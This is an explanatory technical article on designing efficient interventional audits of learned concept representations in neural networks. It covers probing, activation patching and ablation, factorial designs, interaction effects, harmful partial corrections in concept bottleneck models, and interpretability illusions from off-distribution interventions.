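# Efficient experimental designs for interventional audits of learned concept representations

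## What an interventional audit tests and why its cost grows

An interventional audit is an experiment on a trained neural network. The auditor changes part of the network's input, or overwrites part of its internal state while it runs, and measures whether the network's representation of a concept responds as it should. For example, a score for good service in restaurant reviews should rise when someone rewrites a complaint about the waiter as praise, but should not change when someone rewrites the sentence about the soup. Audits are difficult because twenty things to change, with two settings each, combine in more than a million ways, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher developed factorial experiments for agricultural trials.

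### Reading a concept and testing it

At each layer, a model turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". The model's representation of a concept is a structure in activation space that predicts the concept's presence and causally affects the associated behaviour.

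Often that structure is a direction. In some older word models, roughly the same vector leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about a linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, layer, definition of the concept and data. An audit has to specify these too.

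Researchers usually find a concept by probing. They collect labelled examples, record the model's activations, and fit a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, to the activations. If the classifier's score predicts the labels of new examples, the concept is decodable. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

A perfect AUROC does not establish what a probe's score measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with two probes. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance attribute, each either 0 or 1. The first probe outputs T, and the second outputs T + 0.5N. On the second probe, positives score 1 or 1.5 and negatives score 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every positive above every negative. Changing N while holding T fixed changes only the second probe's score.

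This happens with real probes too. Klein trained probes for service sentiment on reviews in which service and food sentiment agreed 90 percent of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, editing only the food sentiment moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. Training on uncorrelated data removed most of this systematic shift. The size of the shift depends on which edits count as clean, and the two language models Klein used to filter the edits often disagreed, but the choice of filter hardly changed the ranking of the probes.

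More data of the same kind would not expose the fault. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with shape-based labels 26 percent of the time. Held-out pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so both lack combinations that the source never produces.

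The definition also has a causal half, because a concept may be decodable and still play little part in what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. They ranked these directions by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Removing directions that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 versus 8.5 percent, so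 the evidence is stronger for the order of the effects than for the size of the gap.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a starker case in Gemma 3 4B, where a direction in the activations separated prompts about gains and losses already settled from prompts about gains and losses still on paper, even on new prompts. Pushing the activations along that direction did not change the median wager or the median appetite for risk. A poor choice of direction probably doesn't explain this null result. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did find that the direction that best detects a concept differed from the one that best changes behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But they also found that steering worked best at or towards the difference between two groups' average activations, which is the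 kind of direction Walsh and Barkett used. The null result covers only one family of interventions in one small model, and the pushes also spoiled the format of many answers.

The two kinds of evidence sometimes agree. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats it as having learned a representation of the board, because probes recover the state of each square from the activations, and editing those activations changes the predicted moves to match the edited board.

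### Changing the input and changing the internal state

An auditor can intervene on the input or on the network itself. Input interventions edit the text or re-render the image while leaving the network unchanged. They test what the network's representation tracks in the outside world, but they cannot show how the network uses that representation.

In an interventional audit, the auditor has to change the model's internal state and let the rest of the computation run. The effect is the difference in some output measure between the ordinary run and the altered one. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or an average value, which removes the component's contribution. Patching replaces it with the value that the same component takes on another input. The auditor can also set a concept's value directly to a chosen number.

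*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network with two hidden neurons computes the logical AND of two inputs. It adds the neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. On the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −1.2 and the answer is "false". Overwriting the first neuron with 1.34 changes the result to 0.48 and the answer to "true".

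The auditor can instead patch the first neuron, which holds 0.60 on the input (1, 1). If the neuron stored only the first input, copying that 0.60 into the run on (0, 1) should turn the answer to "true", since both inputs would then count as 1. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, still "false". The patch fails because the network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both. The patch works if the auditor undoes the rotation before swapping. Real models similarly spread concepts over many neurons, so an intervention can easily miss its target or affect something else as well.

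### Four runs of an invented audit

Input edits and internal edits have the same form for experimental design, since in both the auditor chooses a list of settings and measures a number. A *factor* is a thing the auditor can set, such as an object's colour or whether an attention head (one of the parts that move information between words) is on or off. Its settings are its *levels*, coded −1 and +1 when there are two. A *configuration* is a choice of one level for every factor, and a *run* is one evaluation of the model at one configuration on one prompt, image or fixed evaluation set. The *response* is the number measured, which may be a probe's score, a difference between two output scores, or the model's error on its task. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) prefers task error to a probe's score because task error shows directly whether predictions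 depend on a factor.

Suppose a vision model scores images for the concept "mug", and an auditor renders the same mug in two colours against two backgrounds.

| Colour | Background | Mug score |
|---|---|---|
| white (−1) | kitchen (−1) | 0.90 |
| red (+1) | kitchen (−1) | 0.88 |
| white (−1) | street (+1) | 0.86 |
| red (+1) | street (+1) | 0.40 |

Changing the colour or background does not change whether the object is a mug, so all four scores should be about equal. Any response to colour or background is *cross-talk*, which means that the representation of one concept changes with a factor that should not affect it.

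The *main effect* of colour is the average score of the red mugs minus the average score of the white ones, 0.64 − 0.88 = −0.24. For background it is 0.63 − 0.89 = −0.26. These averages hide the fact that the score falls sharply only when both features change. Repainting the mug in the kitchen lowers the score by 0.02, and moving the white mug to the street lowers it by 0.04. Doing both would lower it by 0.06 if the separate effects simply added up, but it lowers it by 0.50. The extra 0.44 is due to the *interaction*, the part of a joint effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. By convention, the interaction effect is half the difference between colour's effect on the street (−0.46) and in the kitchen (−0.02), which gives −0.22 and puts it on the same scale as the main effects.

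One formula reproduces the table. With x1 for colour and x2 for background,

score = 0.76 − 0.12·x1 − 0.13·x2 − 0.11·x1·x2

The constant is the mean of the four scores. Each of the other *coefficients* is half of an effect, because a factor moves two units from −1 to +1. StatsRef's *Factorial designs* also notes this doubling.

### From four configurations to a million

The same expansion works for any number of factors. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, write the response as a sum with one term for every subset S of the k factors, including the empty one:

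response(x) = Σ b(S) · (product of the levels x_i of the factors i in S)

A set of k factors has 2^k subsets, so there are 2^k coefficients. To find b(S), the auditor multiplies the response at each configuration by the product of the levels of the factors in S, sums the results, and divides by 2^k. This requires no assumption about how the model works, because any response to two-level factors has such an expansion. Measuring all 2^k configurations without noise determines every coefficient exactly.

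| Factors | Configurations | Main effects | Pairs | Triples | Larger products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 848 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,047,225 |

A complete experiment is easy to run with five factors and feasible for most models with ten. With twenty factors, a hundred prompts per configuration and ten runs a second, it takes about 121 days. Audits of internal components start with even more factors. A small language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads has 144 on-off factors and about 2 × 10^43 configurations, which is too many to ever test in full.

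The last column of the table shows where an auditor may be able to use fewer runs. Of the million coefficients for twenty factors, only 1,351 (counting the constant) involve three factors or fewer. If the rest are close to zero, a few thousand well-chosen runs might be enough. But that is an assumption about the model, and it can be wrong. Shyamal and colleagues mention pairs of genes in which one compensates for the loss of the other, so that only disrupting both has a large effect. Networks contain backup components that behave the same way. Also, when an auditor tests only a subset of the configurations, different effects can have identical patterns of plus and minus signs. The auditor then cannot distinguish those effects from the data, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

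### Changing one factor at a time

An obvious way to limit the number of configurations is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time, restoring each before changing the next. This takes k + 1 configurations for k factors, or 21 for twenty, and many people learn it as a rule of good science. The method has two separate faults, though the lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* go too far in saying flatly that it doesn't work.

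Changing one factor at a time wastes runs. Suppose the auditor makes N runs, each with independent noise of variance σ². In a balanced factorial design, every factor is at +1 in half the runs and at −1 in the other half. Each main effect is then a difference between two averages of N/2 runs, so every run contributes to every estimate, and the variance is 4σ²/N. A one-at-a-time plan with equal repeats gives each of its k + 1 configurations only N/(k + 1) runs, and each effect compares just two configurations. The variance is 2(k + 1)σ²/N, which is larger by a factor of (k + 1)/2. For three factors the ratio is 2, which agrees with the software firm Stat-Ease's example, where one-at-a-time testing needs 16 runs to match the precision of 8 factorial runs. For twenty factors the ratio is 10.5, and repeating the baseline more often than the other configurations lowers it to about 7.5 at best.

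How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. A deterministic network always produces the same output for the same prompt and configuration, so the noise in an audit comes mostly from drawing different prompts or images. An audit that uses a single fixed prompt may have no noise, in which case the waste disappears.

The other fault of one-at-a-time testing is that it measures each effect at a single baseline. This problem remains even without noise, so repeating the runs does not fix it. In the mug example, an auditor who starts from the white mug in the kitchen sees changes of −0.02 and −0.04 and wrongly concludes that the concept is nearly free of cross-talk. In the expansion, the change due to colour at that baseline is twice the difference between colour's own coefficient and the interaction's, 2 × (−0.12 + 0.11) = −0.02, so two sizeable coefficients nearly cancel. With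 more factors, the sum includes the coefficient of every product that contains colour, with signs that depend on the baseline.

Some researchers defend one-at-a-time testing for particular purposes. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer simulated experimental plans on 66 responses from 27 published full factorial experiments. An adaptive one-at-a-time plan, which keeps each change that helps before trying the next, did better than standard balanced fractions when noise was small or interactions were large. However, they judged plans by how much they improved an engineering design, not how well they estimated effects. The result therefore gives some support for using an adaptive plan to find one bad configuration, but much less for using it to estimate the size of cross-talk.

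Bettonvil's *Full Screening Another View at One-Factor-at-a-Time Designs* describes a variant that can find a single positive parameter among the 2^m − 1 belonging to m variables in only m + 2 observations, provided that no parameter is negative. Auditors of networks can seldom guarantee this. When Tiwari and colleagues removed larger sets of directions, the later removals pushed the answers the opposite way and partly undid the effect of the earlier ones.

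The case for varying several factors together is therefore strong, and the variance calculation requires only that the chosen configurations be balanced, not that all 2^k be run. But the choice of configurations matters, because three of the four mug runs look healthy and an auditor who skipped the fourth would pass the model. Any larger audit has to skip most configurations, so the auditor must decide which to leave out and know which failures may then go unseen.

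## Turning the failures to be caught into measurable effects

An auditor who can test only some configurations should choose them so that any fault changes a number the audit measures. To do this, the auditor has to turn a vague claim such as "The model represents mugs correctly" into a list of effects that must be present, each with a given sign, and effects that must be absent.

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, measures the failures of methods that locate an attribute inside a language model. If a method has found where the model stores a city's country, overwriting that part should change the model's answer about the country (the Cause score) and leave its answers about the continent and language unchanged (the Isolation score). *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) applies the isolation requirement to each prompt. A prompt queries one attribute,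 so intervening on any other attribute should not change the answer.

Combining the two scores loses information. *RAVEL*'s final score is a weighted average of them, and with equal weights an intervention that does nothing would score 50%, because its isolation is perfect. Scores also vary by attribute. In *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the task, all five methods did worse on country than on continent or language. Reporting each required effect separately is safer.

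### Six failures and their patterns

Let c be the factor for the concept, with −1 for absent and +1 for present, and let the other factors be things that should not affect the response. If the representation is sound, expanding the response into coefficients gives a large positive coefficient for c and roughly zero for everything else. No coefficient in a real network is exactly zero, so the auditor should fix a tolerance before the first run, such as a tenth of c's coefficient.

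| Failure | Pattern in the response | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No response to the concept | Same score with the concept present or absent, in every context | c and all products containing c are near zero |
| Cross-talk | Score changes with a factor that should not matter | A coefficient without c is not zero |
| Dependence on context | The concept's effect shrinks, grows or reverses with another factor | A product of c and other factors is not zero |
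| Backup hides a loss | Removing A or B alone changes little, removing both changes a lot | A, B and their product have similar coefficients |
| Rare combination | Score is wrong only when several factors take particular levels | Many small coefficients, up to the product of all the factors involved |
| Harmful correction | Replacing a wrong internal value with the true one increases the error | Loss rises on a step that should lower it |

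A zero main effect does not establish the first failure. If adding a mug raises the score by 0.4 in a kitchen and lowers it by 0.4 in a street, the main effect is zero although the model responds strongly in both places. The model's response to the mug depends on context, which would need a different repair from the first failure.

The sign of a change in a concept's score matters as much as its size. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the regions of a bird photograph that display certain concepts. The scores of several of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, yet the model still named the right species. An auditor who recorded only the predicted species, or only the size of each change, would have passed the model.

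For the backup, suppose the output falls by D when components A and B are both gone and does not change otherwise. With −1 for intact and +1 for removed, the fall is

D/4 · (1 + xA + xB + xA·xB)

When either of two components is enough to produce the output, and removing both changes it by D, an auditor who starts from the intact model and removes one component at a time measures no effect for either. A balanced design can detect both, because each has a main effect of D/2 when averaged over the settings of the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such a pair to an OR gate and point out that starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time does find both. For an AND gate, where the output needs both components, removal finds both and restoration finds neither. So a one-at-a-time audit should at least include both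 removal from the intact model and restoration from a corrupted run.

The same arithmetic makes rare combinations hard to find. An extra fall of D in one combination of t two-level factors spreads over 2^t coefficients, each of size D/2^t. In the mug audit, the extra fall of 0.44 gave coefficients of size 0.11, which would have been 0.014 if the combination had involved five factors.

### How the response scale creates and removes interactions

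Half of these patterns involve interactions, and whether two factors interact depends on the scale used to measure the response. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by giving each a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. An auditor has removed two components that favour the right answer. Restoring either one adds 2 to the logit difference (right answer minus wrong), whether or not the other has been restored.

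| Restored | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Loss (−ln probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| A only | −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 |
| B only | −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Joint change minus the two separate changes | 0 | +0.28 | +0.46 |

The same four outputs lead to three different conclusions about how the components interact, depending on the scale. In logits, the components do not interact. In probability, they seem to reinforce each other, since restoring both adds 0.48 and restoring either alone adds only 0.10. In loss, they seem partly redundant, since restoring both lowers the loss by 3.33, less than the 3.78 total from restoring each separately.

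Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each component adds its output to a running total, and the logits are almost a linear function of that total. The components' contributions to the logits therefore add up unless one component changes what another does. Effects on probability don't add up this way. By their account, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is worse for exploratory work, because all the credit goes to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold.

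The choice of metric has changed published findings about where computation happens in a model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL in which the ratio used to compare effects at the last word of the subject was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 when measured in logit difference.

Logit differences can make damage look like a repair. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model moves the difference towards zero, as a repair would. Recording the two logits separately exposes this.

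Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulated example of an interaction that is significant for the raw outcome but disappears when the outcome is log-transformed. No transformation can remove an interaction in which an effect reverses, helping in one context and hurting in another.

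The mug interaction involves no reversal, so a change of scale could in principle remove it. Converting the scores to logits does not, because repainting the mug still lowers the logit by 0.20 in the kitchen and by 2.22 in the street. A scale that stretched the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 to match the gap between 0.40 and 0.86 would work, but there is no reason to use one. The auditor of a network's internals should usually take the logit difference as the main response, name it before the runs, and compute the other measures too, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model. When the question is whether a user ends up with worse answers, loss or accuracy is the right response. Loss and accuracy can disagree, since a change that makes predictions much worse on a few images can raise the average loss while accuracy improves.

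### Corrections that make the output worse

That question arises with concept bottleneck models, which predict in two stages. The first stage scores named concepts in an image, such as "black wings", and the second, the label predictor, predicts the species from those scores. A user can replace a wrong score with the true value. Each concept is a factor, set to −1 if the user leaves the model's score and +1 if the user corrects it. A configuration is the set S of corrected concepts.

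Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, write R_S for the average loss after correcting the concepts in S, and define intervention harm as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. The correction is harmful if η(S) is positive. They call this endpoint harm when S contains every concept and partial harm otherwise.

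The most commonly suspected failure is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training favours encoding that information in the score for, say, tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites the information about spread. Accuracy figures may not reveal leakage at all. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models with perfect concept and task accuracy. After the researchers corrected every concept, one model matched the task accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short.

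Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating all leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to them is too inaccurate to use. With 22 concepts for 200 bird species, a model without leakage reached 47.6 percent accuracy. A hybrid model that also passes unnamed numbers (the residual) to the label predictor reached 73.3 percent and gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual to hold everything about the label that the input contains and the named concepts lack. Localisation requires the information about each concept to be in the part that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, the hybrid was trained partly to minimise its loss with all concepts corrected.

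Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions do not prevent harm. They construct models with exact localisation, an arbitrarily small gap in sufficiency and arbitrarily large harm. Their construction has one named concept C and one unnamed factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is C + bU. The model's concept score Ĉ is wrong with probability p. The residual is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they match, and the label predictor recovers U by comparing the residual with Ĉ.

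Suppose b = 3, C = 1 and U = 0, so the target is 1, and the model wrongly scores the concept 0. The residual is 0 because Ĉ and U agree. The label predictor therefore decodes U as 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1. The residual is still 0, so the label predictor decodes U as 1 and outputs 1 + 3 = 4, an error of 3. The correction has raised the squared error from 1 to 9. The average harm is (b² − 1)p, which is 0.8 for p = 0.1. Lowering p brings the model closer to sufficiency, but raising b keeps the harm large.

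The theorem is less alarming than "arbitrarily harmful" sounds, because it depends on a target that can grow without limit. The correction changes the output only when the concept was wrong, so if the loss could not exceed 1, harm in this construction could not exceed p. The construction also has only one concept, so the proof does not show a case where correcting some concepts is unsafe but correcting all of them is safe.

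With two concepts, correcting one score can cause an error that correcting both does not. Suppose the target is C1 + C2 + 3U, and the two concept scores are both wrong with probability 0.1 and otherwise both right. The residual stores whether Ĉ1, Ĉ2 and U contain an odd number of ones. When both scores are wrong, correcting both flips two of the three values, so the parity stays the same and the label predictor still recovers U. Correcting only one changes the parity but not the residual, so the predictor recovers the wrong U.

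| Corrected | Mean squared error | η(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 |
| First only | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Second only | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Both | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The main effect of correcting either concept is −0.1, so on average each correction seems to help a little. The interaction is −0.9. An audit that estimated only main effects, or tested only the fully corrected state, would approve this model. Training on the loss with all concepts corrected would not fix the model, because that loss is already zero. Such failures can occur because, as Verghese and colleagues explain, a partial correction mixes true scores, wrong scores and a residual computed alongside the wrong ones, and the label predictor may never have been trained on such a mixture.

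### How often partial corrections do harm

Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on synthetic data with five named concepts, few enough to test all 32 subsets and 120 orders of correction. With ordinary training, 84 percent of the orders passed through a harmful state. Training on the fully corrected loss made correcting all five concepts safe on average, but correcting only some of them could still cause harm.

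They then used photographs of 200 bird species, with 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. Training on the fully corrected loss lowered average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything now helped. But 91.2 percent of the orders contained a harmful intermediate state, and the worst such state raised the loss by 0.0054 on average.

Their remedy adds a penalty to training. At each step they draw a random set S and one more concept i, and penalise the model by any increase in loss that correcting i causes on each example. The penalty can directly change only the residual and the label predictor, not the concept scores, so the model cannot avoid it by predicting concepts worse. On the birds, it cut the worst partial harm to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent. Accuracy was 78.1 percent, against 77.9 for ordinary training.

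The share of harmful orders probably overstates the problem, because any loss increase above 10⁻⁸ counted as harm. The worst-case figures may understate it, because they cover at most 25,088 of about 10¹⁵ intermediate states.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) reports larger drops on a synthetic task of classifying robots by their body parts. One type of model, ECBM, was 87.3 percent accurate without corrections, 85.0 percent after at most one correction per robot, 85.4 percent after at most three, and 91.0 percent after all corrections. The standard errors for the first three figures are above one point, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A standard concept bottleneck model had no drop on the same task, and its accuracy rose from 84.5 to 91.8 percent with the first correction.

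Common practice could easily miss such a dip. Following earlier work, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrects whole groups of concepts in random order. It averages five repetitions and reports a steady rise in accuracy. That average can rise steadily even if accuracy drops partway through some of the orders, and correcting whole groups doesn't test the effect of correcting a single concept.

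Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor performance after corrections always indicates leakage, but that good performance does not rule it out. They found that in models that represent each concept by a vector, more leakage can even accompany better responses to correction.

The "always" is safer for full corrections than for partial ones. For example, a model with no leakage might give a positive label when exactly one of two concepts is present. If the model gets both concepts wrong, the label is still right, but correcting only one concept makes the label wrong.

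Skirzyński and colleagues use a more direct test, in which they overwrite each concept with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changes no answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from removing the extra information in the unrounded score. On concept lists that software had labelled or chosen, rounding lowered accuracy about as much as inserting the true values did.

### Which subsets to test

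Testing no corrections and all corrections is necessary but far from sufficient. Users will mostly correct a few concepts, so small subsets should be tested next, and random correction orders cover them poorly. With 50 concepts, 512 random orders will almost certainly cover every concept corrected alone, but only about a third of the 1,225 pairs and under 3 percent of the 19,600 triples. Testing every single concept and every pair requires 1,275 configurations. This takes little compute because the concept scores stay fixed and only the label predictor has to run again. If the label predictor is a single linear layer, as in the bird experiments, testing all the triples is feasible too.

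Larger subsets require sampling, and the natural unit to sample is a step, which compares a set S of corrections with and without one more. If no step raises the loss, then no subset is harmful. Computer scientists study this problem as monotonicity testing. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes a tester that checks random steps. For n factors, checking a number of steps proportional to n/ε gives at least a two-thirds chance of catching any function that would need changes in more than a fraction ε of its configurations to become monotone. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) proves the same rate. For 50 concepts and ε = 0.01, the tester needs some multiple of 5,000 steps.

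That guarantee barely covers the cases most users face, in which only a few concepts have been corrected. With 50 concepts, nearly all subsets contain about 25, and fewer than one random step in ten billion starts from three or fewer corrections. The auditor should therefore draw the size of S first, uniformly from 0 to 49, and then its members, as Verghese and colleagues do in training.

The audit should deliberately test concepts that tend to occur or fail together, first correcting the whole group and then only part of it, because correcting part of such a group is most likely to produce a combination of concept values that the label predictor was not trained on. If users will follow a rule, such as correcting the least certain concept first, the audit should also test the subsets that rule produces.

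## Checking that an intervention changes only what it names

Auditors calculate effects on the assumption that setting a factor changes only that factor. Partial corrections in concept bottleneck models can violate this assumption, as can interventions inside any network. A patch or an ablation can put the network in a state that no input would produce, and its response may then be poor evidence of how it treats real inputs.

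### States that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods. The methods were adding the average difference between two groups, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or subspace so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a natural comparison set was. The paper tested each method in one setting, so its results show that the problem is not limited to one method, but they don't show how often it occurs.

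Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer's weights multiply the change by zero, it has no effect on the rest of the network. If the network uses only the sign of some quantity, a patch that gives that quantity an unusual size is also harmless.

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that illustrates the harmful case. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to either of the two class B inputs changes the answer to A, as intended. For one input, this patch works through the first unit, which also responds to a natural A input. For the other, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. Both patches count as successes, even though the second relies on a pathway that the circuit never normally uses.

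A hidden pathway can also create an interaction. In an extended version of the circuit, the output also depends on a context value. The second patched input gives class A when that value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. According to the published weights, no unpatched input gives class C until the value passes 1.25. If the audit included context as another factor, with levels 0.5 and 1, the design would correctly measure an interaction between patch and context that the unpatched circuit does not have.

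To address this, Grant and colleagues add a loss when training DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patched state should have, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. A modified loss replaces the usual training objective and penalises distance only along the directions that carry the variables. On synthetic data with ten classes, it cut the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, kept success above 99 percent, and found directions that transferred better to a held-out group of classes. The modified loss has not yet been tested on a real language model, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

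### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how a patch along a single direction can produce the expected answer without changing the variable the model uses. This can happen when the patched direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Activations along a disconnected direction differ between prompts but have no effect on downstream layers. A dormant direction is one where activations are the same on every prompt, although changing them would affect downstream layers. Patching along either direction alone does not affect the output.

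Patching along the diagonal between a disconnected direction and a dormant direction changes the output. The two prompts differ along the diagonal because they differ along its disconnected part, but the patch moves the state along the whole diagonal, including the dormant part.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. Suppose an auditor runs it on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 3. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, through the value the network normally uses. Patching only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is also 3. In this case the change in output comes entirely from the second value, which is zero on every input unless patched.

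Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce Mary and John, describe John giving something away, and stop where the model should supply "Mary". They used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the names, in one layer of neurons (an MLP layer) and in the running total of the components' outputs. The table gives the share of the logit difference between the names that each patch removed. A share above 100 percent means that the patch reversed the model's preference on average.

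| What the patch replaced | In the MLP layer | In the running total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Intervening on the learned direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although intervening on the layer's whole activation had almost none. Removing the component of the direction that is disconnected from the model's output eliminated most of that effect. The direction learned in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and further checks supported it as the model's own representation.

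Researchers disagree about whether the first result should be called an "illusion". Wu and colleagues, in a 2024 reply quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps the roles of the genuine and illusory directions. In GPT-2, however, an equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so this argument against calling the result an illusion is weaker there.

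Tanyel and Ayvaz address the dispute by measuring how the effect of patching part of a state compares with the effect of patching all of it. If an auditor splits a state into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects of small changes add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. In six small models, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Much of this excess comes from the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Just before the output, the median DAS effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the whole-state effect, the median gap was 3 percent.

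This matters for an audit that measures effect sizes, whichever side is right about the word, because a direction with an inflated effect makes its factor look too important. But the illusion cannot be detected from effect size alone. In the toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, and the direction in GPT-2's running total has a larger effect than the whole state even though it passed the other checks.

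In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways. They planted such pathways, inactive on all test prompts, in four language models, so they knew which successes depended on them. When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on a pronoun task went mostly through them, compared with at most 7 percent on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. Their test would have missed unnatural combinations of individually normal values, so these figures are lower bounds at best.

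### The replacement value is part of the factor

Internal factors often have a level called "removed", but an auditor can remove a component in several ways, such as replacing its value with zero or with its average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary choice because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's attention heads by the effect of removing each alone. This ranking identified backup heads with an AUROC of 0.603 with zero as the replacement, 0.691 with a value from another prompt or position, and 0.753 with the average. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that scores varied more with zeros, and suggests that a set of heads can score well on its own partly because zeroing the others removes interference.

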